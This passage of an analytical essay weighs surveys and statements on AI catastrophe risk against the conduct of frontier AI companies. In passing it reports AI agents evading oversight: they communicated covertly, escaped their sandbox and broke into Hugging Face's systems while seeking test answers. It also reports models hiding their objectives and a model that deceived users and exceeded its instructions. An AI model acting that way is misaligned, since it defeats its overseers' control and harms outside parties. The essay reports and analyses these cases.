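| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Paused some experiments for seven months | Fairly little | A small research community | Speculative |
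| Transmissible bird flu, 2012 | Paused for over eight months | Two completed experiments | Few laboratories | Fairly well understood |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Called for nobody to create them | Little, with the goal at least a decade away | Few laboratories | Detailed but untested |

Researchers seem able to pause work without knowing how it would cause harm, since Berg and his colleagues stopped over a danger they could barely describe. Knowing the mechanism does seem to help people decide whether a danger is real. Bethe could show that atmospheric ignition was very unlikely because he knew what would have to happen.

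A better explanation is that the scientists had little invested in the work they stopped. The biologists who decided not to make mirror bacteria gave up a distant goal, and Berg lost some time on one experiment. The flu researchers had more invested, but they promised to pause for only 60 days. In all three cases, the scientists could also continue most of the work in their field. For example, researchers can still make mirror versions of single molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

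Agreement is easier when there are few competitors. If each laboratory independently has a 90% chance of joining a pause, the chance that all of them join is 66% with four laboratories and 12% with twenty. But people don't necessarily stop when they lose a competitor. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. Nearly all of his colleagues, who had by then spent years on the work, stayed.

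Three pauses and one check are too few to establish which of these features matters. If half of all hazardous projects had low sunk costs, and sunk cost made no difference to whether scientists stopped, three pauses would still all involve low sunk costs one time in eight. Someone who tries several features is quite likely to find one that fits by chance. These cases are also famous partly because the scientists spoke publicly. There is no comparable list of scientists who worried and carried on, or who dropped an experiment without telling anyone.

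These cases show that insiders sometimes raise a danger against their own interests. Teller, Berg and Adamala could see the possible harm early because they knew the work so well. But only the mirror-life researchers called for abandoning their goal, and they did so before anyone was close to reaching it.

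## What AI developers say about the risk of catastrophe

Biologists called for nobody to create mirror bacteria when doing so was still at least a decade away. Many AI developers warn of a comparable disaster from systems they are building now. Some estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe, often called p(doom). These estimates vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, with Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks it is effectively zero.

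Experts' views vary so widely that anyone can find one to quote in support of their own, so surveys are a better guide to what AI researchers typically think. But most surveys cover researchers in general, only some of whom work for frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general models.

### Five studies of AI researchers

In the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the Berkeley research group AI Impacts questioned people who had published in the previous year at six leading venues for AI research. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey from University College London (UCL). Field's survey went mostly to authors at one of the venues that AI Impacts used, and *What to Do When AI Builds Its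 Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes later interviews with researchers from companies and universities. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the views of an expert panel that answers new questions every few months.

| Study | When | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 authors | 15% | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
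| O'Donovan and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 4,260 researchers | 4% | The one thing that most worries you about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| Field, survey | Published 2025 | 111 researchers and engineers | 10% | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| Field, interviews | August to September 2025 | 25 researchers | Not a random sample | Views on AI that automates AI research | 20 called it one of the most severe and urgent risks |
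| Forecasting Research Institute | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | Expert panel | Not a random sample | Chance by 2100 that AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

### What a median of 5% means

Grace and colleagues asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version of the question. Their mean answer was 16.2%, much higher than the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

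Other respondents, chosen at random, got slightly different versions of the question. Those asked about only the next 100 years again gave a median of 5%. Those asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI systems gave a median of 10%. This is logically backwards, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a disaster. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small difference between groups could have moved the median from 5% to 10%. But naming a cause may also make a disaster easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

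Wording had a much larger effect elsewhere in the survey. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others forecast the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the answers should have been close, but the forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The two sets of questions also differed in their instructions and in what came before them. Even so, a forecast that can move by 69 years for reasons like these is imprecise, and so is the estimate of a 5% chance of extinction.

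About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction. A newspaper could truthfully report either that most AI researchers are optimistic about AI or that about half of them see a real chance that it will destroy humanity.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to asking researchers for a probability of extinction. A researcher who has never thought about extinction must come up with a number when asked, and 5% is a convenient way to say "unlikely". People who are not used to thinking in probabilities may write 5% when they mean one in a million.

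Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers several such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One is that people worried about AI were keener to take part. Grace looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so committed campaigners did not produce the figure. But this also weakens the case for treating 5% as expert knowledge, because if people who had barely considered the question gave the same median as everyone else, many of the answers were probably first guesses.

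### How much non-response could matter

AI Impacts invited around 20,000 people to take its survey, and 85% of them did not. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received a payment, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so it is unlikely that many people quit over the questions about extinction.

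Some groups replied less often than others. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher estimates of the risk. These lower response rates can therefore bias the result in either direction.

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. These figures could be too high if people who held this view were more likely to reply. For example, if 40% of respondents held it and people who held it were twice as likely to reply as people who didn't, the true share would be 25%, which is much lower but still one AI researcher in four.

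These answers are also three years old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not listed them on its blog by January 2026. Views in this field can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that could do every task moved 13 years earlier.

### Why "greatest worry" gives a different picture

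The UCL result seems to contradict the AI Impacts one. The typical researcher in the AI Impacts survey saw a 5% chance of catastrophe, yet only 3% of those in the UCL survey named existential risk (extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) as their main worry.

The same person could contribute to both results. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction and a 70% chance that it will flood elections with false information. They would answer 5% in one survey and probably write "misinformation" in the other. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for only one worry, so anyone who ranked extinction second would not appear in the 3%. In the AI Impacts survey, more than half of respondents also thought each of six more ordinary scenarios warranted substantial or extreme concern, including false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality.

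The UCL researchers also asked an open question about people's worries, while AI Impacts asked specifically about extinction. Open questions are better for learning what people already have on their minds, but worse for learning what they believe about a subject they seldom think about.

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team tried automated methods for sorting the thousands of replies, then coded them by hand. A reply such as "losing control of it" could count as existential risk or as something milder, so the 3% figure depends partly on how the coders classified such replies.

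Still, the two figures are hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of extinction, with about 8 billion people alive, means 400 million expected deaths, far more than a researcher would expect from most other harms. Someone who believed in the 5% and ranked dangers by expected deaths would surely name extinction. Many researchers may not rank their worries this way, or may not believe the number they give. Others, like the nuclear workers at La Hague, may know about the danger and prefer not to dwell on it. The two surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, because different people answered them. A researcher could do so by asking the same people both questions in random order.

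Non-response is a bigger problem for the UCL survey. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%, and says the UCL team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers and reported no effort to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is defending its own survey, so it has a reason to look for faults in a rival one. But even if people whose main worry was extinction were only half as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 6% instead of 3%. Missing replies are therefore less likely than the wording to explain the contrast between the surveys.

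O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL want policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public, "rather than speculating on future potential risks." Their question suits that aim, just as a question about extinction suits a group that studies the long-term effects of AI.

The two surveys' results are more similar on overall attitudes. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the UCL respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks.

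In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, because someone can think that a danger deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it. But a company or a campaign group could cite only the figure that suited it.

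### Whether company researchers differ from academics

The evidence that AI has an affiliation effect like the one among toxicologists is thin, and some of it points the other way.

AI Impacts reports that industry and university researchers both gave a median risk of at least 5% in 2023. That rules out a large group of industry researchers putting the risk near zero, but the two medians could still differ moderately. Most people in industry also don't work at a frontier company.

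In Field's survey, people rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, as one would expect if self-interest shaped their views. But they were less likely to think that safety work wastes time or that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI. At most 18 of the 111 respondents worked in industry, so chance could easily produce differences this small.

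The safety researchers differ from both groups. Selection probably explains much of the difference, because people who think AI is harmless seldom choose to work on making it safe. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship.

Field found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about the arguments for concern. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal was. The finding is only weak evidence that learning the arguments makes researchers see more risk, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject.

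The 25 interviews dealt more directly with what company researchers expect. Participants came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. They discussed what Field calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more powerful successor, which then designs a still more powerful one. Company and academic researchers largely agreed that this was possible, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth.

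On this subject, insiders were more inclined than outsiders to expect a dramatic outcome. They may have known more, since companies use systems internally that outsiders have not seen. Selection could also explain the difference, because people who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to join a company trying to build it. So could self-interest, because a belief in explosive growth makes a researcher's work seem more important and their shares more valuable. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

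They also don't show that company researchers think any given AI system is more dangerous. The expert panel's forecasts suggest that a different expectation about speed could be enough to produce a different estimate of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts gave these median probabilities for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years:

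| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose two researchers accept the figures for 2100 and consider only these two futures. If $r$ is the chance that someone gives to rapid progress, their overall estimate is

$$10\% \times r + 2\% \times (1-r)$$

A researcher who thinks rapid progress is 80% likely puts the risk of catastrophe at 8.4%, while one who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely puts it at 3.6%. The first estimate is more than twice the second, even though both researchers agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be.

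*Introducing LEAP*, an account of the panel's first results, reports that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. If the risk under moderate progress lies between the risks under the other two, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is about 4% to 8%. This estimate is rough because it combines averages and medians from different rounds, and a commenter argued that the institute had misreported the results of the question about progress. It is still similar to the AI Impacts median, and the panel considered the matter at more length and had to state its assumptions about progress. The two figures don't measure quite the same risk, however, because humans could permanently lose control of their future without 10% of them dying.

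The panel's experts were also more worried than the public about smaller disasters. They gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while members of the public gave 35%. Forecasters with strong records of accuracy gave 70%, which suggests that the experts' figure doesn't merely reflect the usual pessimism of people who study AI.

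A preference for slowing down is also different from an estimate of risk, since someone might favour a slowdown to protect jobs without expecting a catastrophe. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may have changed since 2023, when Grace and colleagues found disagreement over whether faster or slower progress would be better, but the result could also reflect a different sample or question. The survey's response rate and exact wording are needed to tell which.

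### What executives have said

Leaders of frontier AI companies have described the danger in stronger terms than the typical survey respondent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), collects several of their statements. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization at 10% to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Elon Musk of xAI called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization."

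In 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known critics of the AI race, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, which is close to Amodei's range. By contrast, Midgley and his critics disagreed about how dangerous leaded gasoline was.

The dates of these statements allow a limited test of self-deception. Altman wrote his in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, and Musk made his in 2017, six years before he founded xAI. If a financial stake had led them to deny the danger, their warnings should have stopped after they founded the companies. But in 2023 Altman signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The test can't detect a smaller change, because neither man gave a number at the start. Either man's private estimate of the risk could have fallen by half while he used much the same words.

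Executives also have strategic reasons to talk about catastrophe. A warning that a product could end civilization implies that it will be extremely powerful, which may interest investors. It can also help a company recruit people who care about safety, and make its leaders sound responsible to regulators. But such warnings also give politicians a reason to restrict the company and customers a reason to distrust it. Because executives have incentives both to overstate and to understate the risk, it is hard to say whether the probability an executive gives in public is likely to be higher or lower than the one they privately believe.

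### Jacob Coxon's resignation and other warnings from staff

In September 2026, several employees gave warnings. The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew the most attention. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits it with putting AI safety in the spotlight. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports Coxon's warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence.

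Coxon gave up a job, so the resignation is better evidence of sincere belief than a statement that required no sacrifice. Like Stockton Rush's dives, though, it doesn't show that the belief is correct. People also leave jobs for several reasons at once, and may emphasise the one that sounds best.

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher estimated the risk over the next ten years at above 10%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

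*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Readers can't rank how worried these people are from their estimates alone. Williams's figure assumes that nobody intervenes. If he thought there was an 80% chance of an intervention that removed the danger, his overall estimate would be 14%, which is within Amodei's range. A risk over ten years is also a stronger claim than the same risk with no end date. Amodei was describing a catastrophe for civilization, which many people could survive.

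Some insiders avoided numbers and used words like "possible" and "meaningful," which could each describe a risk of 1% or 40%. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human intentions, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

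The warnings did follow new evidence. Axios describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If insiders' estimates rose after that, a natural explanation is that they knew more about the risk. But colleagues' warnings may also have influenced them. When one person resigns publicly and several well-known researchers agree, it becomes easier for everyone else to speak up. This could reveal existing worries, and it could also persuade people who hadn't been worried.

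### Why volunteers are not a sample

These statements show that some people who build advanced AI say it could kill everyone, but not how many agree. Suppose 100 of a company's 5,000 employees think a catastrophe is more likely than not. They are only 2% of the staff, but if each gave one interview, a new one could appear every week for nearly two years. A journalist looking for a striking estimate will also prefer an employee who puts the risk at 70% to one who puts it at 2%.

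*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that audience members at a Harvard University event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before hearing a discussion of the subject. The mean was 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered almost the same question for AI Impacts. Part of the gap may come from the change in wording, the two years of AI progress between the surveys, and the fact that the audience were not a sample of AI researchers. But self-selection probably contributed too, since people who choose to attend a discussion of extinction are likely to be concerned about it already.

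The same caution applies to the videos of AI company employees collected by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, and to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees. Even a large group of volunteers is not a representative sample, because it leaves out people who disagree or who stay silent for fear of losing their jobs.

Selection can also hide worry. A survey of Anthropic's current staff would no longer include Coxon. Employees who stay may also keep quiet for fear of harming their careers or the value of their shares.

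No representative survey of frontier company staff appears to exist. The AI Impacts survey reached people through their publications, so it would miss employees whose companies keep their work secret. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closer, but only 20 of its 76 industry members worked at five leading AI companies. Even if the institute had picked those 20 at random, and 10 of them put the risk above some level, the share of their colleagues who would do the same could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

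*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes surveying researchers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek as a first step towards a joint pledge to walk out. But a survey tied to a walkout would probably attract the most worried employees and put off those who feared their employer would find out.

A neutral organisation could get better evidence by drawing names at random from the companies' staff lists and promising anonymity. About 385 replies would be enough to estimate the share of staff who hold a view to within 5 percentage points, if nearly everyone invited took part. The organisation could ask people how likely they think extinction is and what worries them most, record their roles and shareholdings, and contact people who had recently left. The companies would have to supply the names, and each would risk a public finding that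 its own staff thought the work was too dangerous.

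## What AI companies do, set against what their people say

Frontier AI companies may never share their staff lists for a survey, but anyone can see which models they release, what they promise and which laws they oppose. Like the mortgage managers' home purchases, this conduct may reveal beliefs that people keep to themselves. It may also show that they don't act on the beliefs they state.

A company's conduct is harder to interpret than a manager's purchase of a second home. The manager was spending their own money, while a company's decisions result from arguments between people who disagree, and also depend on rivals, customers and regulators. Conduct is the best evidence of belief when a company makes a real sacrifice, as Jacob Coxon did by resigning, and gets no obvious commercial benefit.

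### The promise to pause

Several frontier companies publish safety frameworks, which state what dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. According to the blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic was then worth about $4 billion. Version 3.0 of the framework, published in February 2026, replaced that promise with goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against.

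The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, and a panel of seven experts grades the companies for the index. Some companies now make their pledges depend on what competitors do. This can make a pledge ineffective, because if four companies each promise to pause once the other three have paused, none of them ever has to.

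Over the same period, the companies made other parts of their frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind added sections on manipulation, on models whose aims differ from what their developers intended, and on systems that only its own staff use. Anthropic committed to outside audits, and Meta described possible dangers in more detail. These changes require more testing and reporting, whereas the pledges they weakened could have stopped a product. The institute also urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

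A company could have good reasons to drop a pledge to pause. It may have learned that its original limits were badly set, or decided that pausing alone would only put a less careful rival in the lead. But all four companies loosened their pledges, as NASA did with its engine rules. The pledge also required little of them in 2023, when dangerous abilities seemed further off, and keeping it in 2026 would have required much more. The companies did at least change their rules in public documents, so outsiders could see the changes.

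Anthropic kept another promise when it refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a security risk, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic is still fighting that designation in court. It has shown that it will lose business over a principle, but this principle concerns what governments do with AI, and Anthropic could uphold it without slowing its own research.

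### Staff, money and computing power

There are few reliable figures for how much the companies spend on safety. OpenAI made the clearest promise in July 2023, to devote over four years 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. In May 2024 it dissolved the team responsible. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning, but didn't give a percentage. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

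Even an exact figure for the share of work devoted to safety would be hard to interpret. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count that work as safety or as product development.

Test results are easier to compare than budgets. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports that when it tested safeguards against misuse under identical conditions, Anthropic's and OpenAI's held, while xAI's and Google's did not.

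### Lobbying

In 2023 Sam Altman urged the US Senate to require federal licences and outside audits for advanced AI. By 2025 he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, as the Future of Life Institute records. OpenAI's Greg Brockman also helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million and aimed to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the group's later trouble raising money. Brockman's donations aren't company policy, but Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, has pointed to OpenAI's own efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

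A company can take the danger seriously and still oppose a particular law, since the law may be badly written or different states may make conflicting demands. A company that objects for those reasons should have a better rule to propose. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Voluntary safeguards have some value, but the company could drop them later, which it couldn't do with a compulsory audit.

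In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin, an opponent of Anthropic, accuses the company of lobbying against mandatory safety frameworks and of mostly withholding support from SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the largest developers. Anthropic eventually wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk backed the bill outright, although it would have applied to his company xAI.

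### The breach at Hugging Face

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing to sell shares to the public. Three days later it became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic said that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and that AI might be close to building its own successors without much human oversight.

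The US government delayed two releases that summer. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it directed Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of trusted partners for GPT-5.6. These restrictions are better evidence of officials' worries than of the companies' own.

AI agents in OpenAI's training runs found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant to prevent both. In July, agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the test answers.

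OpenAI had received several warnings. One of its teams noticed some of this behaviour in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff closed the gaps they knew about, and the tests resumed. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face a few days later. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

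At OpenAI, people repaired the immediate fault and carried on, and one team's observations didn't reach the people who needed them. BP and NASA had made similar mistakes. Many people at OpenAI were openly worried about losing control of AI, but the staff on call still didn't stop a test. People can believe a catastrophe is coming in some years and still see today's alert as a technical nuisance.

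OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. It locked away the main model responsible and delayed its frontier training runs, a real setback in a race measured in months. OpenAI's framework defines a "critical" level of danger at which it has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm it. The company did pause some of its work, but it isn't clear that the framework was the reason, because an embarrassing breach of another company's systems would have been reason enough.

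### Calls to slow down and new models

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities would accelerate beyond people's power to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development.

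Senior people signed it, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one later. Executives therefore gave up very little by signing, because it committed their companies to nothing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment and said he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

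OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday in September. That Sunday its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reports. Amodei published an essay that month calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman quickly agreed. Their companies both launched new models the same month, according to The Jerusalem Post, which quotes Geoffrey Irving's summary of their position: "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot'".

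The launches don't quite contradict the calls. Pachocki's "for much longer" didn't rule out a release that week, and a company that had just slowed its training could still have finished models to sell. To tell whether training had slowed, outsiders would need to know whether the companies were using less computing power to train their next models, and the companies don't publish that.

Better evidence came on 28 September, when news broke that OpenAI was scrapping the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done badly in alignment tests, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so the company gave up an improvement that customers would probably have paid for.

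The decision also made some commercial sense. A model that deceives its users and oversteps its instructions is a poor product and could expose the company to lawsuits. OpenAI could also wait, since it had launched three other GPT-6 models that same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Even so, this is the clearest case in 2026 of a frontier company withholding a planned product because of its own safety tests. Because OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, outsiders can't tell how bad the results would have had to be for it to withhold a model it needed more urgently.

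Outside testers don't always get to test a model before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, reportedly had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 beforehand, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

### Risk warnings in Anthropic's share filing

Companies that want to sell shares to the American public must first tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic warned in its filing, made public on 26 October 2026, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. It said its models had become better at hiding their objectives, so it might become less able to measure how well they were aligned. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

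*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) also reports Anthropic's admission that its models' abilities might advance faster than it could develop and test safety measures. Anthropic disclosed too that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations, although it found no sign that they had pursued goals beyond their tasks.

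These warnings are weaker evidence of what executives believe than they seem. Investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, so lawyers tend to list every risk. A careful lawyer would probably have included extinction whether Anthropic's executives put the chance at 1% or 25%. But because of the warnings, the executives cannot later claim they never considered the possibility.

The length of the warnings isn't much evidence either. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335 for Anthropic. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 pages out of more than 250. By word count, Anthropic's warnings are more than four times as long as those Meta published when it went public. But Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company whose technology nobody expects to cause human extinction, used 50,400 words to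 Anthropic's 69,800. Much of Anthropic's list covers ordinary matters such as keeping staff and dealing with regulators.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an everyday engineering problem. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down alone, that its main business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Amodei had signed a statement in July warning that progress of this kind might outrun human control.

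Anthropic's legal form gives it some room to act otherwise. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty would help directors defend an expensive decision to delay a model, but it doesn't oblige them to make one.

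### Whether stronger warnings go with stricter conduct

If leaders acted on their stated estimates, companies whose leaders expect more danger should be more careful. The July 2026 Index is the most recent attempt to grade all the companies on the same scale. The figures in brackets are the panel's average scores, where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | What its leaders have said about the risk | Index grade | Conduct |
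|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe | C+ (2.66) | Dropped its pledge to pause; called for a coordinated pause mechanism; refused some military uses |
| OpenAI | Altman: no recent figure, but signed the 2023 statement on extinction | C (2.28) | Weakened its pledge to pause; delayed training after the July breach; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive: signed the same statement | C (2.01) | Widened its framework; weakened its pledge to pause |
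| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive: deception by AI is among the "longer-term theoretical risks" | D+ (1.32) | Published a fuller framework; weakened its pledge to pause |
| Z.ai | Peng Zhang, chief executive: signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe | D- (0.88) | No published framework |
| xAI | Musk: 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" | F (0.65) | Published a framework that doesn't tie test results to release decisions |
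| Mistral | Leaders play down or dismiss extreme risks | F (0.33) | No published framework |

Of these leaders, only those of Anthropic and xAI gave a probability. Their figures are almost the same, but Anthropic has the highest grade and xAI has an F. So a leader who states a high risk does not necessarily run a careful company. Similarly, the chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese company, supported a ban on superintelligence while the company had no published safety framework.

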